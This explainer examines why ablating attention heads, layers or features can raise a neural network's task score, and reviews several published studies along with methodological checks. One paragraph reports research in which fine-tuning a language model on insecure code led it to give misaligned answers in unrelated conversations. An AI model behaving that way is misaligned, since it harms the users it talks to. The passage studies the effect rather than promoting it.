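|---|---|---|
| A | (U, V, 0) | bV |
| B | (U, 0, W) | aU + cW |

Both tasks include U in the input, but the answer depends on U only in task B. A model that predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs should therefore multiply U by 0 on task A and by a on task B.

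Nguyen and colleagues train a single attention layer with three heads, each of which can read all three inputs. The layer uses the standard softmax attention, but they set it up symmetrically, so that its output simplifies exactly to a weighted sum. Call the weights on the three inputs w_U, w_V and w_W. Each is the sum of one contribution from each head, and each contribution has the form

o × v × tanh(q × k),

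where q, k, v and o are four trained numbers. The average squared errors on the two tasks, which the paper calls risks, are

risk on A = w_U² + (w_V − b)²

risk on B = (w_U − a)² + (w_W − c)².

The training loss is a quarter of the sum of the two tasks' risks. It is lowest when w_V = b, w_W = c and w_U = a/2, which is halfway between the best values of w_U for the two tasks. With t = a/2, each task then has a risk of t², and the training loss is t²/2.

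The three heads can split the weights in many ways and still give this same best prediction. For example, each head could supply a third of every weight. But the theorem shows that if the trained parameters start out random and small enough, gradient descent almost always puts nearly all of each weight in a single head.

A likely reason is that a head's contribution is approximately o × v × q × k while those four numbers are small, so the gradient for each number is proportional to the product of the other three. If all four start at 0.02 in one head and at 0.01 in another, they grow eight times as fast in the first head at first. The gap widens until the first head supplies the whole weight, leaving little error to drive growth in the other heads.

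Each weight is equally likely to end up in any of the three heads, independently of the other two weights. The weights on V and W each have a 2/3 chance of being in a different head from the weight on U. The probability that the head with the weight on U contains neither of the other two is therefore (2/3)² = 4/9.

If that head is removed, w_U becomes zero and the other weights stay as they were.

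| | Intact | Head removed | Example with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk on task A | t² | 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Risk on task B | t² | 4t² | 1 → 4 |
| Joint loss | t²/2 | t² | 0.5 → 1 |

These values are exact in the limit of very small starting numbers. Removing the head makes the model perfect at task A but doubles the joint loss, which training had reduced to its lowest possible value.

The probability of a gain on task A is higher than 4/9. If the head that carries the weight on U also carries the weight on W, which task A does not use, removing it still brings task A's risk to zero. Task B's performance is then worse, with a risk of 4t² + c². Including these cases, a single removal makes the model perfect at task A with probability 2/3. In the remaining third of cases, the same head carries the weights on U and V, and removing it leaves task A with a risk of b², which is an improvement only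 if b is smaller than t.

### How this differs from superposition

In the theorem, the three inputs already have directions at right angles to one another, so there is no interference between features. The conflict is over how strongly the output should depend on U. Adding heads would not resolve it, because the loss depends only on the sum of their contributions. In superposition, by contrast, adding enough dimensions would give every feature its own direction.

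A more flexible model than the weighted sum could resolve the conflict in the theorem. The zero in each input identifies the task, so the model could ignore U on task A and use it on task B, which the weighted sum cannot do. A language model can often use its prompt to distinguish solving an arithmetic problem from continuing a web page, so we should expect this kind of conflict mainly where it doesn't completely separate the tasks.

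The theorem may not explain the gains in real language models, because the model it describes is much simpler than a real transformer. Its weight matrices cannot mix features, and it trains on the exact average loss instead of a finite sample of text. Nguyen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help construct and prove the theorem, and say that they checked the results themselves. The effects of removing a head are easy to confirm from the formulas above, but the claim about how gradient descent divides the weights depends on a longer proof.

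### Heads that interfere across languages

In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) looked for harmful heads in XLM-R Base, a multilingual model with 144 attention heads. Researchers who study multilingual models use "interference" more broadly than above, to mean the drop in performance that often occurs when a fixed-size model learns more languages. Held and Yang suggested that some heads specialize in one language and add noise when the model processes another.

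The researchers trained the model further on English examples of two tasks. In XNLI, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In part-of-speech tagging, it labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The researchers then estimated each head's Shapley value in each language. This value is the average change in accuracy from switching the head on, over many random choices of which other heads are already on.

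A head's Shapley value can differ from the effect of removing that head from the intact model. Suppose two heads do the same job, so that accuracy is 80% with either or both of them and 50% with neither. Removing only one has no effect. But each head adds 30 points if it is switched on first and nothing if it is switched on second, so its Shapley value is the average, 15 points. Held and Yang considered only cases where at least half of the heads were on, to keep the estimates relevant to a nearly complete network.

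For each language, researchers used 512 examples to find heads whose values were negative with high confidence. They then set those heads' outputs to zero and measured accuracy on a separate test set.

| Task and language | Heads removed | Intact | Random heads removed | Chosen heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, English | 4 | 84.1% | 81.5% | 85.1% |
| XNLI, French | 5 | 77.7% | 73.0% | 79.7% |
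| XNLI, Thai | 7 | 70.6% | 67.4% | 73.3% |
| XNLI, Chinese | 9 | 73.5% | 70.8% | 77.2% |
| XNLI, Swahili | 5 | 63.4% | 63.5% | 63.8% |
| Tagging, Urdu | 4 | 67.3% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| Tagging, Chinese | 18 | 50.2% | 55.3% | 62.6% |

On XNLI, accuracy rose in all 15 languages, by an average of 1.6 points, and 12 of the gains were statistically significant. On tagging, the method found harmful heads in only six of 13 languages, and removing them significantly improved performance in all six. These gains were measured on separate test sets, so they are unlikely to come only from luck in the search.

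The paper's largest reported gain is a 24.7% relative increase in Chinese tagging accuracy, which is a rise of 12.4 points. Removing 18 random heads raised accuracy by 5.1 points, about two fifths as much. Part of the improvement therefore does not depend on finding heads that interfere with Chinese, and may come from disturbing a model that was doing badly.

The fifth head in layer six gives the clearest evidence of a trade-off between languages. On XNLI, its Shapley value was positive for Swahili but strongly negative for the other 14 languages. Held and Yang leave open whether this difference comes from something about Swahili itself or from its having the least text in the model's original training data.

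Most of the XNLI gains are harder to explain by heads specializing in one language. The heads' Shapley values were strongly correlated across every language except Swahili, and even English improved. This suggests many of the removed heads were unhelpful for the task in nearly every language, though they may still have been useful for predicting text, the model's original objective, or for other tasks.

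The published accuracies show how well the model handles each language without the heads chosen for that language. They don't show how removing the heads chosen for Chinese affects French, so they measure the gains from removal much better than the harm. Judging by the Shapley values, removing the fifth head in layer six would generally hurt Swahili, but these values are averages over many partly ablated networks, not direct measurements of the harm.

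### Stored knowledge and the text in the prompt

A language model may have learned one answer in training and be given a different one in its prompt. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, found that some of the attention heads affecting the model's answer, called memory heads, draw on stored knowledge, while others, called context heads, draw on the prompt. The two sources conflict in later layers, where the model combines them. Removing selected heads could make the model rely more on either source.

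Suppose a model has learned that Park runs a company, but a document in the prompt names Lee instead. The memory heads add 2 to Park's logit, the context heads add 1.5 to Lee's, and all other contributions are equal.

| | Document names Lee: Lee's lead over Park | Document names Park: Park's lead over Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Memory heads removed | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Context heads removed | −2 | 2 |

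Removing the memory heads corrects the model's answer if the document is right that Lee has recently replaced Park, but introduces a mistake if the document is wrong. A test would show only the benefit if all its documents were up to date, and only the harm if they were all false.

When the document agrees with the model's memory, as in the last column, both groups of heads support the right answer, and removing either group reduces that answer's lead. This reduction would not affect accuracy in the example, but it could on a harder question where the lead was already smaller.

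Jin and colleagues caution that the heads may do more than retrieve knowledge from memory or the prompt, so removing them could also affect tasks in which memory and the prompt don't conflict. The results show that heads can compete over an answer, but their directions don't have to overlap for this to happen. Two heads can oppose each other by writing directly to the logits of different names.

### What researchers have measured about overlap

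Overlap is easiest to measure at the end of a network, where the weights give a direction for each possible answer. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096-dimensional vectors. At least some of the token directions must therefore overlap. A standard bound in the survey by Shi and colleagues implies that 128,000 such directions, scaled to length 1, have a typical dot product of at least 0.015 in absolute value. This is small, but the effect of overlap also depends on how many features are active and whether they push in the same direction, as the earlier example showed.

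Stevinson and colleagues studied how overlap between features makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that cause a wrong answer. An attack can slightly change many features at once so that the interference from each change favours the same wrong answer.

The researchers first used small linear networks with more classes than dimensions. The changes found by a standard attack method closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In another experiment, they forced one class's direction to be at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

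They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied the number of dimensions just before the output.

| | 2 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the cosine similarity between class directions | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual effects of an attack on other classes | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 58.7% | 89.3% |

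When the directions overlapped more, the overlaps better predicted which other classes an attack would affect. The classifier with two dimensions was also much less accurate, so overlap was not the only difference between the networks. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. Their experiments show that interference can change an answer, but they do not show that removing a component can improve one.

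Researchers usually have to estimate a language model's feature directions. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions chosen from a large set. Shi and colleagues report that these estimates can split one feature into several, merge related features, or differ between training runs. An overlap between two estimated directions may therefore reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

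A single neuron can respond to several unrelated properties even without superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions but neither direction lines up with a neuron, each neuron can respond to both features even though they do not interfere.

Some evidence from language models fits the idea that changing one feature also changes those that overlap with it. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Minegishi and colleagues examined why training a model on insecure computer code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Minegishi and colleagues proposed that strengthening the features in the training examples also strengthens harmful features in similar directions. When they removed the half of a mixed training set whose features were closest to toxic ones, the number of misaligned answers from Gemma-2-2B fell from 87 to 57. Removing the same number of examples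 at random reduced misaligned answers less. But using a language model to judge directly which examples to remove worked about as well, so the result does not show that overlap was the cause.

The survey also describes a large gain from ablating estimated features. In an experiment called SHIFT, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify people's professions from a language model's activations. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then examined the features that affected the classifier and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession.

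The researchers tested the classifier on data where gender no longer predicted profession, and measured its accuracy on the group of people for whom it did worst. Removing 55 of the 67 features raised this accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0% for Pythia-70M, and removing 43 of 46 raised it from 18.2% to 50.0% for Gemma-2-2B. Removing the same number of random features made almost no difference.

This gain resembles the conflict in the theorem more than interference between overlapping features. Using gender helped the classifier on its training data and hurt it on the balanced test, so the best weight on that feature differed between the two datasets. This could happen even if the directions for gender and profession were at right angles.

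None of these studies shows that superposition caused an ablation gain in a language model. To show this, researchers would need to identify two overlapping features and show that the removed component writes one of them and that later layers pick up that feature when they read the other. If this interference caused the gain, the gain should be larger on items where the interference is stronger, and it should disappear if researchers cancel the interference but leave the component in place.

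## Which checks separate an artifact from real harm?

Measuring whether the ablation also lowers the aggregate training loss is the only check that directly tests for net harm. The others help explain why the score on one task rose. A researcher can run the checks in this order, from the easiest to the most demanding.

| Check | What a positive result excludes | What could still explain the gain |
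|---|---|---|
| Repeat on new questions, with a paired test | Luck in the search or the test set | Everything else, including a quirk shared by all the questions |
| Measure log loss beside accuracy | A few close answers changing while the rest get worse | Confidence, answer bias, a trade-off |
| Measure training loss and unrelated tasks | A trade-off, if the training loss also falls | An effect of the replacement value |
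| Try several replacement values | A quirk of one value | A trade-off, overcorrection by later layers |
| Scale the component from 1 to 0 | An effect that appears only near complete removal | A trade-off, confidence |
| Refit temperature and answer biases | Confidence and answer bias | A trade-off, overcorrection |
| Ablate random components of equal size | A gain from almost any disturbance | A trade-off, answer bias |
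| Retrain without the component | Later layers' unfamiliarity with the replacement | Differences between training runs |

### New questions, log loss and general text

The paired comparison on new questions comes first. If the gain disappears there, it probably came from the search.

The next check is log loss on the same questions. For problems that need a long written answer, a researcher can measure the log loss of a reference solution, but most of the solution's tokens reflect choices of wording, so the result is weak evidence of whether the model would reach the right answer.

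Measuring the aggregate training loss requires a sample of the original training text, or the closest public substitute. The sample has to be large because the expected effects are small. If the change in loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 nats across documents, a sample of 3,000 documents gives a standard error of about 0.001 nats, which is small enough to detect a change of 0.01. If the training loss rises while the task improves, the likely explanation is a trade-off, and tests on unrelated tasks can show which abilities got worse. But the value used to replace the removed part's output may also have caused some of the rise.

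### Replacement values and fitted constants

If a gain appears under zero ablation but not under mean or resample ablation, it probably depends on the replacement value. A gain under all three is stronger evidence of real harm, but later layers that overcorrect could still cause it, since all three methods remove what those layers were correcting.

Optimal ablation needs more care, because a constant fitted to a task's right answers can create a gain by itself. Replacing a component's output with the optimal constant a\* is the same as replacing it with its mean, then adding the fixed vector a\* − mean. Therefore

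gain from a\* = gain from mean ablation + gain from adding a\* − mean.

The last term is a small amount of task training. In GPT-2 small, for example, the constant for one head has 768 numbers, and gradient descent adjusts them to make the right answers more likely, as it would when training one of the layer's biases.

Suppose a component always outputs zero, and the model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability on a test where "yes" is right 80% of the time. The model's log loss is 0.693 nats. Replacing the component's output with a constant that adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the "yes" logit lowers the loss to 0.500 nats. The 0.193-nat gain comes from the constant, because the component had no effect.

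To detect this, the researcher can leave the component in place and fit a constant c to add to its output, so that later layers receive h(x) + c. In the example, this produces the same 0.193 nats, so removing the component contributed nothing. The researcher can also fit a\* to the intact model's predictions, as Li and Janson did, so that the constant contains nothing learned from the right answers.

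The same comparison is a stricter test of net harm if the researcher fits both constants on training text and measures the loss on new text from the same source. If the best replacement constant gives a higher loss than the intact model, the component's response to its input was helping. If it gives a lower loss than both the intact model and the model with c added, that response was raising the loss.

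### Turning the component down gradually

Scaling the component's output by a factor s, and lowering s from 1 to 0, shows how the improvement changes as the component is gradually removed. The following log losses, in nats, are for three invented components tested on two-choice questions.

| s | Steady opposition | Silent unit | Too strong for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.410 |
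| 0.75 | 0.252 | 0.313 | 0.304 |
| 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.313 | 0.252 |
| 0.25 | 0.160 | 0.313 | 0.246 |
| 0 (removed) | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.277 |

In the first case, the component subtracts s from the right answer's lead, so even a slight reduction in s helps. In the second case, the component's normal output keeps a later unit inactive. That unit switches on only when s falls below 0.25, and it then pushes towards the right answer. Removing the component gives the same gain in both cases, but in the second case the component was not opposing the right answer.

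The third component helps on half of the questions and hurts on the other half. Removing it lowers the loss by about 0.13 nats, but keeping it at a quarter of its strength lowers the loss slightly more, so the component has some use for this task but is too strong.

If the component has a large constant output, scaling it towards its mean is more informative than scaling it towards zero:

output = mean + s × (h(x) − mean).

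It also helps to plot the training loss for the same values of s. In a fully trained network, that curve should be almost flat at s = 1. If it is flat there but the task curve slopes, this suggests a trade-off. A smooth task curve does not rule out a change in confidence, because the final rescaling also changes smoothly. It also does not rule out every hidden pathway, since one could open at s = 0.95.

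### Refitting the intact model

A researcher can change the intact model's confidence and its preference for certain answers directly, by replacing each answer's logit z_i with

z_i/T + b_i,

where T is a temperature and b_i is a bias for answer i. A four-choice test needs only one temperature and three biases, because adding the same amount to all four logits has no effect. The researcher fits these numbers on the discovery set and measures the result on the test set.

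The fairest way to compare the models is to refit both. Suppose the intact model's log loss falls from 0.80 to 0.62 nats after refitting, while the ablated model's falls from 0.65 to 0.61. The gain from ablation was 0.15 nats before refitting but only 0.01 afterwards. Nearly all of the original gain could have come from changes in confidence and answer preference, without the model getting better at telling the questions apart.

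The biases are useful only when the same few answers recur. In open-ended arithmetic, a researcher can still refit the temperature, but this never changes which token ranks first. A better control is to give the intact model a few worked examples in the required format and check whether the gain from removal disappears.

### Random removals of the same size

If removing random sets of components gives a similar gain, the gain is not specific to the chosen set. Each random set should contain the same number of components as the chosen set, preferably from the same layers. If the choice makes no difference, the chance that at most k of N random sets do as well as or better than the chosen set on new questions is about (k + 1)/(N + 1). For example, the chosen set would have about a 1% chance of beating all of 99 random sets.

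Random removal is a weak control when it removes a large part of the network. Removing half of a model's attention heads at random usually ruins it, so almost any carefully chosen set looks good in comparison. A harder test compares the chosen set with random sets that raise the training loss by about as much.

### Training without the component

Training a new model without the component lets every layer adapt to its absence. The researcher also has to train models with the component, using the same data and several random seeds, because the difference may be smaller than the normal variation between runs. This retraining is practical only for small models. The result shows whether the architecture needs the extra capacity, but not whether this particular trained component was harmful, because another part of the new network may take over its role.

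A test that takes less compute is to continue training both the intact and ablated models on the original kind of text for the same number of steps. If the ablated model keeps a lower loss, the removed part is more likely to have been doing net harm. If the intact model catches up, the original training may have stopped too early.

### Gates that learn which heads to turn down

Scaling one head at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of heads. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) instead scales all of a model's heads together and uses training to choose how much to scale each one.

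1. They freeze the model's weights and multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1.
2. They adjust the gates by gradient descent to lower the log loss on a task.
3. Starting from those gates, they fit two more versions, one with a slight push towards 1 (G⁺) and one with a slight push towards 0 (G⁻).

The two pushes are necessary because a gate's value can be accidental. If a head has no effect on the task, changing its gate doesn't affect the log loss, so the gate may stay near 1 even though the head is not needed.

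| Class | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, using ten random seeds for each task. Using a minimum score of 0.5 to classify heads, they found that about 63% were irrelevant to a set of syntax tasks and 65% to common-sense questions. On mathematics, only 39% were irrelevant and 53% were facilitating. Switching off the interfering heads in order of their scores made the correct text more likely, as expected from their classification.

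The classes were much less stable than these averages suggest. Depending on the model and task, between 14% and 59% of heads were interfering in at least one of the ten runs, but at most 1.3% were interfering in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

Suppose a model chooses correctly between two answers 73% of the time, and two heads each add 1 to the chosen answer's lead over the other.

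| Heads left on | Lead of the chosen answer | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 0.667 |
| Either one | 1 | 0.583 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.693 |

Closing the gate on either head improves performance, but closing both reduces it, so the first head may appear to be the interfering one in one run and the second head in another. The problem is overconfidence, which temperature scaling could correct without removing either head.

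In this method, a head is "interfering" if turning it down lowers the log loss on one dataset, given the values of the other gates. Such a head does not necessarily raise the aggregate training loss, and removing it alone from the intact model might not help.

Training the gates is also a form of task training. In another experiment, Nam and colleagues trained the gates of a three-billion-parameter model so that the model did badly when a prompt gave instructions and well when it gave examples. They then tested the model on a task left out of this training, turning singular words into plurals. Accuracy fell from 98% to 0% with instructions, but only to 92% with examples. One number per head is evidently enough to change a model's behaviour substantially.

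### Which checks did three published studies run?

Three recent studies report gains from removing or suppressing parts of a network. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) removed attention heads from models that write code. *TELL-TALE* (Naim, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) removed whole layers from language models. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suppressed heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

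| Check | Code models | Whole layers | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test items | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Paired test | No | No | No |
| Log loss on the task | No | No | No |
| Training loss | No | Perplexity on two other datasets | No |
| Unrelated tasks | No | Partly | Yes |
| Several replacement values | No | No | No |
| Gradual scaling | No | No | Yes |
| Refitting the outputs | No | No | No |
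| Random components | Yes | Each single layer, in one model | Each single head, in one model |
| Retraining | No | Fine-tuning only | No |

### Heads in code models

Katzy and colleagues studied StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters on ten kinds of Java completion. For each kind, they trained a classifier to predict from the model's attention patterns whether its answer would be right. They then zeroed the heads that most influenced the classifier, from one head up to 800. They tested each removal on 1,000 completions that the intact model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong.

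Removing heads helped most when the 15-billion-parameter model predicted the end of a line, where it got a net 271 more of the 2,000 completions right (13.6%). Chance cannot explain this gain, which would be about 6.5 standard errors above zero even if the removal corrected all 1,000 wrong answers and made 729 right ones wrong. But removing heads chosen to suit these completions might help less on others.

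The equal mix of right and wrong answers also makes the gain look larger than it would be for a model that is usually right. If the intact model's normal accuracy is p, and the removal corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share b of its right ones, then

gain in normal use = (1 − p)c − pb.

The experiment implies c − b = 0.271, where c is the fraction of wrong answers that the removal corrects and b is the fraction of right answers that it spoils. At a normal accuracy of 80%, the removal would raise accuracy by at most 5.4 points, and only if it spoiled no right answers. If it spoiled 10% of them, accuracy would fall by 0.6 points.

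Removing random heads, or heads with almost no influence on the classifier, gradually lowered performance, so the gain did not come from disturbing the network in general. However, removing a small number of heads helped whether the classifier associated them with right or wrong answers, so its scores do not seem to identify harmful heads.

Katzy and colleagues believe that several circuits compete for resources inside the model and that removing a few heads settles the competition, though they say this needs more research. Answer bias could be a simpler explanation for the largest gain. If the right answer in the end-of-line task is always the same token, or one of a few, any removal that makes the model more likely to end lines will raise the score. String literals have more varied answers, and the best gain there was 112 completions. Adding a bias towards line endings to the intact model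 would test this explanation, as would adding places to the task where the line should continue.

### Removing whole layers

Naim and colleagues call their method TALE, for task-aware layer elimination. At each step, it tries removing each remaining layer in turn, then permanently drops the one whose removal gives the highest validation accuracy. Removing five layers from a 32-layer model this way means testing 150 versions. Naim and colleagues applied TALE to five models and nine tasks, with 500 to 1,500 validation examples per task.

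| Model and task | Layers removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K-Hard (school mathematics) | 1 | 39.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 2 | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge (science) | 2 | 86.6% | 92.0% |
| Lucie 7B, MMLU (academic subjects) | 8 | 13.0% | 54.0% |

The reported standard deviations, all 0.35 points or less, measure variation between five runs, not the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. With at most 500 problems, the MATH500 accuracy has a standard error of at least two points, so the gain on that test could be due to chance. The gains on GSM8K-Hard and MMLU are far too large to be explained that way.

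Lucie's MMLU result is probably due largely to the format of its answers. The intact model scored 13%, about half of what guessing would give, which suggests that it often failed to produce an answer the scoring program could read. Llama's largest gain also disappears when the prompt contains eight worked examples. The intact model then scores 60.7% on GSM8K-Hard, and the search finds no layer worth removing. But format cannot explain every gain, because Llama still gained 4 to 5 points on two question sets when the scoring compared only the listed options.

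Naim and colleagues also fine-tuned models on each task with and without the removed layers, which is the closest any of the three studies came to retraining.

| Model and task | Gain from removal, no fine-tuning (points) | Gain when both versions are fine-tuned (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 22.0 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 5.0 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | −0.1 |
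| Llama 3.1 8B, Winogrande | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, MMLU | 8.5 | −1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Winogrande | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Four of the six gains vanished, which suggests that removing layers mostly gave the model something it could also get from a little task training. GSM8K is the main exception, although the two figures in that row come from removing different numbers of layers.

Other results suggest trade-offs. When Naim and colleagues removed layers that had seemed dispensable for most tasks in a group, Llama's accuracy fell on four of six tasks, including from 72.2% to 64.7% on CommonsenseQA. They also trained a small transformer only to infer linear functions from examples and found that some of its layers made predictions worse, so the effect does not require training on several unrelated tasks. But the published plot covers only f(x) = x, a narrow part of what the model learned.

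Lucie is the best candidate for net harm. Removing about 10% of its layers lowered its perplexity on WikiText-2 from 46.1 to 36.4, an improvement of 0.24 nats per token, while Llama's rose slightly. However, Naim and colleagues appear to have chosen these layers by perplexity, so they may not be the layers whose removal helped on the tasks. Lucie had also been trained further to follow instructions, so the result does not show that the layers raised the loss used in that later training.

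### Heads in CLIP

Lin and colleagues suppressed heads only partly. They multiplied a head's attention to each part of the image by 0.1, then rescaled the weights so that most of the attention moved to a special token that summarizes the image. Their score was mean recall, the average of how often the right match appears in the top 1, top 5 and top 10 results.

They began by suppressing each of the 144 heads in a Chinese version of CLIP, one at a time. The best single suppression raised mean recall on the validation images from 79.9% to 81.1%. Suppressing all the individually helpful heads together raised it by 2.6 points on those images but only 1.5 on the test images, as one would expect if choosing heads by their validation results exaggerated the gain.

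Their full method used 1,000 image–caption pairs to choose a combination of heads. It either ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates the best combinations, or trained a gate for each head. In the smallest English model, the genetic algorithm raised mean recall on the MS COCO test set from 58.9% to 61.5%. The largest gain in the study was 11.1 points, when the largest Chinese model found captions for images from all of COCO-CN. That collection includes the 1,000 pairs used for the search, but they make up only about 5% of its images, so better matches for those images could account for less than three points of the gain. On the separate test set, the same model gained 6.7 points.

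The scaling sweep makes a sudden off-distribution effect less likely. As Lin and colleagues reduced the multiplier on the heads from 1 to 0.02, mean recall rose to a peak at 0.1 and then fell. The heads therefore seem useful for this task but too strong at full scale. If they chose the heads using a multiplier of 0.1 and then varied it, that choice may partly explain why recall peaked there.

Results on other kinds of image suggest that removing heads may help with some images at the expense of others. In the smallest English model, removing the heads chosen by the genetic algorithm also improved top-1 recall on a different collection of natural images, from 74.8% to 77.4%, but reduced it from 17.1% to 14.6% on pictures of code, calculations and written text. CLIP was trained on image-text pairs from across the internet, including many images unlike the photographs in MS COCO, so heads that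 are unhelpful for photographs may still have lowered its training loss.

Fine-tuning can produce similar gains without suppressing any heads. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the intact Chinese models on the same 1,000 pairs, the results on COCO-CN ranged from 0.1 points worse than suppression to 2.2 points better. On a second set of photographs, suppression did better by at least 1.3 points in two of the three models and by 0.06 in the third. Choosing which heads to suppress may therefore be a safer way to adapt CLIP with little data than full fine-tuning, but the gain could come from that adaptation even if no head does net harm.
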